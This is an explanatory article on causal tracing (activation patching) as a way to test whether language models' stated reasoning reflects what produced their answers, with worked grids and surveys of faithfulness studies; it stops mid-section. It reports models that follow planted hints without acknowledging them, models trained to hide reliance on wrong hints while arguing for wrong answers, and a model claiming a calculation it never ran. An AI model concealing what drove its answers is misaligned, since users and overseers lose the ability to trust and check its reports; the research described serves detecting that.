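# Causal tracing of language models as a way to find where their explanations go wrong

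## Why a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its answer

Causal tracing, also called activation patching, is a method for finding which internal states of a language model an output depends on. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in a chosen respect, copies a state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The output can be an answer or the model's explanation of its answer. An explanation may be wrong about the subject of the question, and it may also be wrong about the model if the reasons it lists had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

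Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question, writes a few lines of reasoning and answers A. An experimenter then adds the line "An expert indicates the answer is B" to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model argues for B on the basis of the subject matter, without mentioning the expert, and answers B.

The added line follows the wording of hints that Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) put into questions from four standard benchmarks in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They had the model pick its most probable next word at every step, so a switch from A to B could be explained by the added line but not by random sampling. They call a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. If the response is motivated, an explanation that doesn't mention the expert leaves out something that changed the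 answer, which is not the case if the response is aligned. A reader who sees only the hinted run cannot easily tell which kind of response it is.

### From the prompt to the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP processes information within each position. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, and brings information from them to the current position in proportion to those weights.

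Attention and MLP layers add their results to the vector at a position and do not replace it. This running sum is the residual stream. In a common design, if $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of what the attention heads of that layer contribute and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP contributes. Each term on the right is a separate vector that an experimenter can record.

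After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. Any reasoning the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

In the question with the expert, when the model is about to produce its answer letter, its input contains the question, the expert's line and the reasoning it has just written. An attention head at the last position can copy "B" directly from the expert's line or from the reasoning, which the expert's line may already have tilted towards B. The model can use either route or both, and the finished text may be identical in each case.

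### Chain of thought, faithfulness and plausibility

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so it may have helped produce that answer. A post-hoc explanation is one that the model writes afterward, so it can only describe what produced the answer, and may do so incorrectly.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues point out that a model samples its reasoning before its answer, but this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer. They call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model generates it after the conclusion is already established, regardless of where it appears in the text. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning generated before the conclusion is established can be unfaithful.

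Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and relies on a convincing explanation whose reasons played no part in the prediction.

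Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who rate how good an explanation seems are rating its plausibility; if they understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Because any explanation of a large model simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would measure faithfulness by degree instead of labelling explanations "faithful or not". The degree may differ between models, tasks or even inputs. In the running example, the reasons given for B might be partly faithful if the model did weigh some of them but the expert's line was decisive.

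The example suggests rationalization, in which an explanation gives reasons for an answer that other causes had already determined. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, defines a close equivalent as intermediate steps that a model constructs retroactively to justify a predetermined answer. The benchmark distinguishes this from chains that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A model can write irrelevant steps without already having an answer to justify.

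### Three kinds of explanation error

People who say a model's explanation "went wrong" may mean any of three things, and a test for one can miss the others.

A model's explanation may accurately report a computation that was wrong. Suppose a model has to work out 7 × 8 + 6, takes 7 × 8 to be 54, and writes that 54 plus 6 makes 60. The explanation contains an arithmetic error, but a good test of faithfulness should pass it because it describes how the model got its answer. The test must establish that the value 54 was present in the computation and that the answer depended on it, without considering the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that any evaluation of faithfulness ignore whether the model's answer is correct, because we should be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions just as well as its correct ones. Fixing such an error means fixing the model's arithmetic, and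 the explanation can help locate the mistake.

A misreport is the reverse case, in which the computation is sound but the explanation describes a different one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example from the company's Claude models. Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers suggest this is because Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

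To expose this misreport, a test has to identify the intermediate quantities that the explanation mentions, here a carried 1, and find out whether the answer depended on them or on something else. Checking the answer can't reveal the misreport, because both methods give 95, and there was no outside influence, such as a hint, to look for.

To show that an explanation is a rationalization, an experimenter must show that something else settled the answer and that the stated reasons had no effect on it. Removing the expert's line and seeing the answer change from B back to A is a first step toward showing that something else settled it. Testing the reasons requires keeping the expert's line and changing the reasons, either as text or as internal states. If the answer stays B, the reasons had no effect. If it changes, the expert's line may have acted through the reasons, by leading the model to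 write a one-sided argument that then led it to B. The explanation would still omit a decisive influence, but it would be wrong to say that the model made up its steps to justify an answer already settled. An explanation could leave out the expert in either case, so the omission alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Anthropic found internal signs that a model had made up some of its stated reasoning on a harder math problem. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, its internal states represented the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value.

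The evidence for backward reasoning is stronger, because the researchers observed it. They inferred that the calculation was missing because they did not see it, and by their own account their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues, whose detailed studies underlie this work, report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. These cases show that faithful and made-up reasoning can look different inside one model, but not how often either occurs.

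### What a reader of the text can and cannot find out

Evidence that models' explanations omit what influenced their answers dates back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern; others claimed that an authority figure had suggested an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the features.

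Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which was either correct or deliberately wrong. One version attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another hid it in made-up metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system containing the answer. After confirming that a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

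The unfaithful explanations in this study were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't rely on a lack of detail to spot them. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models by rewarding them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and they often argued that the wrong option was right.

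Anthropic concedes that these quizzes were contrived, and the questions were not hard enough to force a model to use its chain of thought. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it might be unable to leave the real influences out. The percentages also vary widely by model. When Young tested twelve openly available reasoning models with six types of hint, the rate at which they acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, as in the running example, the overall rate was 53.9%.

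Part of the spread comes from differences in scoring. Scorers have to decide whether a passing reference to "the suggested answer" counts as acknowledging the hint, and when Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 responses, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on which text is scored. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answer text. So people who see only the final answer, as many users do, will miss acknowledgements that appear only in the chain of thought.

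In all these studies, the researchers planted the influence and so knew what to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on ordinary questions without planting anything. The questions came in pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", chosen so that giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the run printed in the paper it argued from the hemispheres in which the two places lie. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the printed run for this question, it didn't use the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different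 continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, and the problem shows only when the two are compared.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful under three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least 5%;
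- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, the highest rate among the production models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was unfaithful on 0.04% (two pairs). Models that reason at length before answering generally did well, but raising Claude's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its unfaithfulness rate, because it invented grounds for a Yes or a No on some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget.

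Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalization of a built-in lean towards Yes or No, but they also mention another explanation. The order of the names may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then base its answer on wrong facts. In that case, the explanation would correctly report a wrong computation. Among the models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of those pairs, which faulty recall cannot explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think that even there the facts change too conveniently to be accidental. Their suspicion is reasonable, but for about half of the pairs, the responses alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

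Readers can catch some bad explanations by following the argument. On a competition mathematics problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though its reasoning contained no such examination. The answer was correct, but what led the model to it remains unknown. For this reason, the authors consider chains of thought more useful for discounting a doubtful output than for certifying a good one.

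Monitoring models through their chains of thought may also become less effective. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. It concludes from these two admittedly imperfect indicators that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

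Comparing a model's answers across prompts reveals more than reading its stated reasons, but it doesn't show the computation behind the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues call what they measure behavioural faithfulness, and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal process. In the question with the expert, running the prompt with and without the added line shows that the line changed the answer from A to B, but not whether it did so directly or through the reasons the model wrote for B. Those two routes pass through different internal states, which an experimenter can overwrite without changing the prompt or the written reasoning.

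## Running a causal trace step by step

The reasoning behind causal tracing comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease directly or through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator.

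The total effect is the difference in outcome with and without the drug, when patients take whatever aspirin they normally would. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it. Any change then comes from the aspirin alone. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $Z$ for the aspirin intake, $x$ for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. For one patient,

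$$\text{total effect} = Y_x - Y_{x^*}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}.$$

The term $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}$ is the outcome for a patient who does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. No doctor can observe this directly, because finding out how much aspirin the patient would take with the drug requires giving them the drug.

The direct effect is the change the drug makes while aspirin stays at its untreated level. In linear systems the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but in others they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers when treated. Language models are not linear, so two internal states that matter only in combination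 can both look unimportant when an experimenter changes one at a time.

Researchers first applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues argued that many methods of the time could show that a model's internal states contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. In a longer version of the work, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), they point out that the doctor's problem doesn't arise with a language model, because an experimenter can run the same sentence with and without a change and record everything in both runs.

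One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set a neuron (a single number within the model's vectors) to the value it had taken in the sentence with "man".

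Vig and colleagues also used attention heads as mediators, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. They did not find this concentration in a model with random weights.

### The three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to factual recall and named the procedure causal tracing. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the name more broadly, as a synonym for activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against the name because some readers take it to mean only the original version, which uses noise.

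The original version works as follows on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the prompt and records the residual stream at every token position after every layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter feeds in the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". Embeddings are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings in a sample of text. The model can still tell that the sentence is about a location, but it has lost much of the information about which landmark, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
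3. In the patched run, the experimenter starts from the same noisy embeddings and overwrites the residual stream at one position, after one layer, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and corrupted states.

Let $o$ be the correct next token, here "Seattle". Let $P(o)$ be its probability in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. Let $P_{*,\,x_i^{\ell}}(o)$ be its probability in the patched run, where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the clean residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

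$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,x_i^{\ell}}(o) - P_*(o).$$

TE is the total effect of the corruption. IE is the indirect effect of one state, measured by keeping the input noisy and giving that state the value it would have had with an intact input. Both definitions are Pearl's, with the noisy subject as "no treatment", the intact subject as "treatment" and the patched state as the mediator, which is aspirin in Pearl's example.

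Each patched run gives the indirect effect of one state, so a full trace needs one run for every combination of position and layer. A seven-token prompt in a 48-layer model requires 336 patched runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise for each text, because a single sample might do unusually little or much damage.

The noise has to disrupt the model's prediction enough that restoring a state can have a visible effect. With much weaker noise, the average total effect was very small, and the effects of single states were hard to detect. Experimenters now often replace the subject with a different one instead of adding noise.

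### A small grid worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has four layers and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Each cell below shows the indirect effect of restoring one state, calculated as the probability of "Seattle" after restoration minus its probability in the corrupted run.

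| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Needle | 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28 | 0.59 − 0.10 = **0.49** | 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| downtown | 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.52 − 0.10 = **0.42** | 0.80 − 0.10 = **0.70** |

Researchers usually plot such a grid as a heat map, in which a large effect appears as a bright cell.

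The model's architecture fixes the values of some cells, whatever the model has learned. The model computes its answer from the state at the last position after the last layer, so restoring that state always brings back the full 0.70. Restoring "Space" or "Needle" after layer 4 has no effect, because no layer is left to carry the information to the last position. "The" comes before the words with added noise, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the states at "The" are the same in the clean and corrupted runs and restoring them has no effect. An experimenter can use these cells to check the code, because a wrong value in any of them means there is a bug.

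The informative cells are the ones whose values the experimenter couldn't know in advance. Restoring "Needle" after layer 2 recovers 0.49 of the 0.70, or 70% of the total effect. Restoring it after layer 3 recovers only 0.14, while the effect of restoring "downtown" rises from 0.07 after layer 2 to 0.42 after layer 3. This suggests that attention in layer 3 moves the relevant information from "Needle" to "downtown", so restoring "Needle" afterwards is too late to recover most of the effect.

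The effects of 0.49 and 0.42 add up to 0.91, which is more than the total effect. The two states lie on the same route, so adding their effects counts much of the same influence twice.

Adding separate effects can also err in the other direction. Yan and colleagues changed pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in a small GPT-2 model, and found that the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others. Vig and colleagues found a difference of only 0.7% to 11.3% between the sum over all heads and the effect of changing all heads at once. Both findings can be true because deviations in opposite directions can cancel out over many heads. To measure the joint effect of a small group of components, an experimenter has to patch them at the same time.

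### The original result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran their traces on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

The averaged heat map had two bright regions. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. The researchers found this unsurprising. The other, which they present as a new discovery, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. It peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state raised the probability of the correct token by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

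Attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so the state at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the question is about the tower's city or its height. A bright cell there therefore can't reflect a response to the question. The state must carry information about the subject that later positions can use once the question appears.

The residual stream adds up the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so the researchers next restored each kind of output separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, which suggested that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. These two peaks can be compared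 with each other, but not with the 8.7 points, which came from restoring one complete residual-stream state.

These averages hide differences between facts. Restoring layer 15 at the last subject token for every text brings the probability to about 17.2% (8.47 plus 8.7), while choosing the best layer at that token separately for each text brings it to 19.5%. The decisive token can also vary. It was "Windows", the first word of the name, in a sentence about who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In some traces, no subject token stood out. Explaining a particular output therefore requires tracing that output, because the average over 1,000 others may not apply to it.

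### Freezing the MLP layers

A bright cell shows that a state matters, but not which later computation uses it. To find out, Meng and colleagues added a second intervention. They recorded what the MLP layers at the last subject token produced in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean state at that token as before, but forced the MLP layers there to keep producing their corrupted outputs. The clean state could still affect the answer through attention and the residual stream, but not through those MLP layers. The test measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, which is the effect a cause still has on an outcome after an experimenter deactivates some of the routes between them.

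Suppose that in the invented grid, freezing the MLP layers cuts the effect of "Needle" after layer 1 from 0.28 to 0.03, but the effect after layer 2 only from 0.49 to 0.45. The effect after layer 1 then depends almost entirely on later MLP layers. The effect after layer 2 hardly depends on them, since the state there already includes the clean output of layer 2's MLP. This suggests that the important step happens in layer 2's MLP.

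In GPT-2 XL, the lowest layers likewise lost their effect when the MLP layers were frozen, while the higher layers kept most of theirs. The researchers did not see this change when they froze attention instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model are essential for recalling a fact. They could not have established this from the heat map alone, because states both before and after the essential step can be bright.

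The comparison with attention is uneven. If the subject has several tokens, the earlier ones are still noisy after a restoration, and attention at the last subject token reads them directly. An MLP layer reads only its own position, which holds the restored clean state plus whatever attention has added since, so the noise reaches it only through attention. Attention may therefore have less clean information to pass on, and freezing it may remove less. The test is good evidence that the MLP layers matter, but it may understate attention's role in combining the tokens of the subject's name.

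### Repeating the trace on other models

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the trace on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, with the same relative noise strength and again ten samples. Freezing the MLP layers opened a large gap that shrank after layer 8, while freezing attention barely changed the curve. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. The researchers think this reflects the model combining the tokens of a name.

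*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found the two bright regions in every language model it tested, using attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. In models built on some of these to answer questions about images, only the late region was active. The researchers took this as a sign that the image models could not use the recall mechanism of the underlying language models.

The division of labour between MLP layers and attention does not hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly predicted facts in each evaluation. The GPT and Llama models showed this division, but in the Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had a larger effect than the MLP layers.

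The freezing test did not confirm this. When Choe and colleagues froze the early attention layers in the Qwen-based models, the effects hardly fell, even though restoring those layers had a large effect. They suspected that freezing did not suppress attention enough. They then set the outputs of attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens fitted the subject. This test again pointed to early attention. The noisy tokens that attention still reads after a restoration may partly explain the disagreement. An experimenter who ran only the freezing test on these models would have dismissed a component that the other two tests identified as important.

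### How to read a bright cell

If restoring a state brings back the output while the rest of the corrupted run is left as it was, that state is sufficient to restore the output in this contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a sufficient state may not be necessary. If either of two states can produce the answer on its own, both cells will be bright, but the model needs only one of them.

A dark cell doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks a clean "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", so only the neuron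 appears bright in the trace, although the model needs the head just as much. Copying corrupted states into the clean run would reveal both.

Restoring the neuron alone can bring back the answer because its clean value already reflects everything the clean run computed before it. Similarly, the state at the bright cell at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL carries the results of all the layers below it, any of which may have computed the information that restores the answer.

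A bright cell does not show that a fact is stored there. In the freezing test, the lowest layers of GPT-2 XL had an effect only when later MLP layers could respond to them, so their states cannot have held the answer in a form that the rest of the model could use without those MLP layers. The states probably carried the subject's identity, which the MLP layers needed to look up the answer.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts, but they supported this with a separate experiment in which they changed the model's weights to alter its output about a subject. Researchers have since disputed whether a trace shows where such an edit will work.

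The brightness of a cell also depends on what differs between the runs. Noise on "Space Needle" removes information about the subject but leaves the words "is in downtown" intact, so the trace mainly finds states that carry that information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the second prompt is instead the same sentence in Italian, the comparison finds the parts that track the language, which may not include the parts that recall the fact.

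Even in a well-chosen contrast, the experimenter replaces a whole vector and gets back one number, which measures how much the vector matters but not which of the many things it encodes made the difference. Suppose an expert recommends answer B in one version of the question and A in the other, and restoring the state at the letter B in the expert's line is enough to bring back the answer B. That state might encode the expert's recommendation, or only that the letter B appeared there. To separate the two, the experimenter needs another pair of prompts in which the letter changes in the same way but nobody recommends anything.

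## Choosing the comparison prompt, the score and the part to patch

Before tracing the expert's influence on the answer B, an experimenter must choose the second prompt, the direction for copying states, how to score the output and how much of the model to patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied several of these choices with the model and task fixed, and found that they could affect which parts of the model looked important.

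### The comparison prompt

A trace can only find states that differ between the two runs. For this reason, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) remark in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the altered prompt essentially defines the task.

Suppose the question in the running example is "Which metal has the lower melting point? (A) gallium (B) indium". The correct answer is A, and the model gives it unless an expert recommends B. The experimenter can change the recommendation, remove it, or change the question.

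| What differs | Clean prompt | Comparison prompt | Expected answers | States the trace can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the expert recommends | "lower"; "An expert indicates the answer is B" | "lower"; "An expert indicates the answer is A" | B, then A | Those that carry the recommended letter |
| Whether anyone recommends B | "lower"; "An expert indicates the answer is B" | "lower"; "The page header shows form letter B" | B, then A | Those that carry the fact that B is a recommendation |
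| The question's content, without a hint | "lower"; "The page header shows form letter B" | "higher"; "The page header shows form letter B" | A, then B | Those that carry what the question asks and which metal fits |
| The question's content, with the hint | "lower"; "An expert indicates the answer is B" | "higher"; "An expert indicates the answer is B" | B, then B | Those through which the content still affects the score |

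The first two comparisons isolate the hint. If restoring the state at the letter B brings back the answer B in the first comparison but not in the second, that state probably carries only the letter, and another position supplies the fact that someone recommended it.

The last two isolate the content. When the hint is present, the model answers B to both questions, so only a score finer than the answer letter can show a difference. If changing "lower" to "higher" barely changes that score, the experimenter knows before patching anything that the content has lost most of its influence.

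Both prompts need the same number of tokens, because patching normally copies a state to the same position in the other run. Deleting the expert's line would shift everything after it, so the table replaces it with a filler sentence. The examples also assume the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, it will probably write different text in the two runs, so the experimenter has to supply the same reasoning in both to keep the positions aligned.

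Multiple-choice questions add a complication because "B" is both a letter and a place in a list. Wong and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a piece of information from internal states, on two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify which option the model would choose, but they could identify its new letter only close to the answer. Probes don't show that a model uses the information they read, but the result suggests that swapping letters will have effects in different cells from swapping option texts. An experimenter who patches only the last position may therefore miss the choice of option and find only the choice of letter.

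### Noise or replaced words

All the comparisons in the table replace words. The original causal tracing method instead added random noise to the embeddings, which requires no second prompt and no matching of token counts. But the model was never trained on such inputs, so the noise may disrupt more than the information the experimenter wants to remove.

Zhang and Nanda looked for such disruption in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads the model uses for this, including "name mover" heads that copy the name they attend to. On normal sentences, the name movers gave Mary an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion, the name movers behaved the same way with the names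 swapped. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers split their attention, with 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John.

They then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. After word replacement, this recovered all of the model's preference for Mary over John (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). After noise, it recovered only about half (0.49), apparently because the noise had also disturbed the heads that use the restored information.

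The choice between adding noise and replacing words also affects the best-known result of causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced words. Across different group sizes, it was two to five times lower with word replacement than with noise. They do not conclude that the peak under noise is an illusion, and word replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

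Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used a simpler check. They asked a 2-billion-parameter chat model which of two statements was illogical, and compared the probabilities of the two answers in the corrupted run. Noise made both answers about equally likely, while word replacement made the model switch to favouring the other answer. Yeo and colleagues took the even split as a sign that noise had damaged the model's understanding of the task, but it could also mean that noise had removed exactly the information that separates the two answers. The attention weights are stronger evidence of a malfunction.

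The check is still worth doing because it takes one run per prompt. In the example, the corrupted run should clearly favour A. If it doesn't, the comparison prompt hasn't produced the contrast the experimenter meant to trace.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, and using noise only if no suitable replacement exists. They also advise trying several replacements, because the choice of words affects the results. They missed most of the three name movers in their experiments on the second "John", but when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, almost every method found all three. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, researchers normally repeat an experiment over many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

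### Restoring a state or damaging it

Restoring a clean state in the corrupted run, as in the original causal traces, tests whether that state is enough to bring back the answer. The experimenter can also copy a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the model needs that state to produce the answer. Researchers call these two methods "denoising" and "noising", even when the prompts involve no noise.

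Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and illustrate this with two small circuits. Let two components, $u$ and $v$, each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the model give the clean answer if the output is 1. The output is the larger of the two values if the components are redundant, and the smaller if the model needs both.

| Circuit | Restore $u$ in the corrupted run | Damage $u$ in the clean run |
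|---|---|---|
| Redundant: $\max(u,v)$ | $\max(1,0)=1$, so the answer comes back | $\max(0,1)=1$, so nothing changes |
| Jointly needed: $\min(u,v)$ | $\min(1,0)=0$, so nothing changes | $\min(0,1)=0$, so the answer is lost |

The results for $v$ are the same. An experimenter who only damages single states will miss both components when they are redundant, and one who only restores single states will miss both when they are jointly needed. Patching $u$ and $v$ together reveals them whether the experimenter damages or restores states, but the experimenter has to suspect the pair first.

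Redundancy is a concern in the running example because the model can get "B" from the expert's line or from the reasoning it has written. If either is enough, damaging the states at only one of them leaves the answer at B. Damaging each in turn could suggest that neither mattered, and damaging only the reasoning could suggest that the model didn't use it. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for the damage, can mislead in the same way.

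Restoring and damaging states also suit different stages of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for important parts with prompts that differ in one small respect. Restoring a state tends to show too few effects and damaging it too many, and a narrow difference reduces both problems. They recommend prompts that differ widely for confirming that a set of parts is complete. The experimenter damages everything outside the set and checks that the model still gives the clean answer.

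Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, so their comparison of noise with word replacement may not hold for damage.

### The score

The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

An experimenter can score the answer B by its probability $P(B)$, by the logarithm of that probability, or by the logit difference $z_B - z_A$, which measures how strongly the model prefers B to A. Any of these scores can be rescaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

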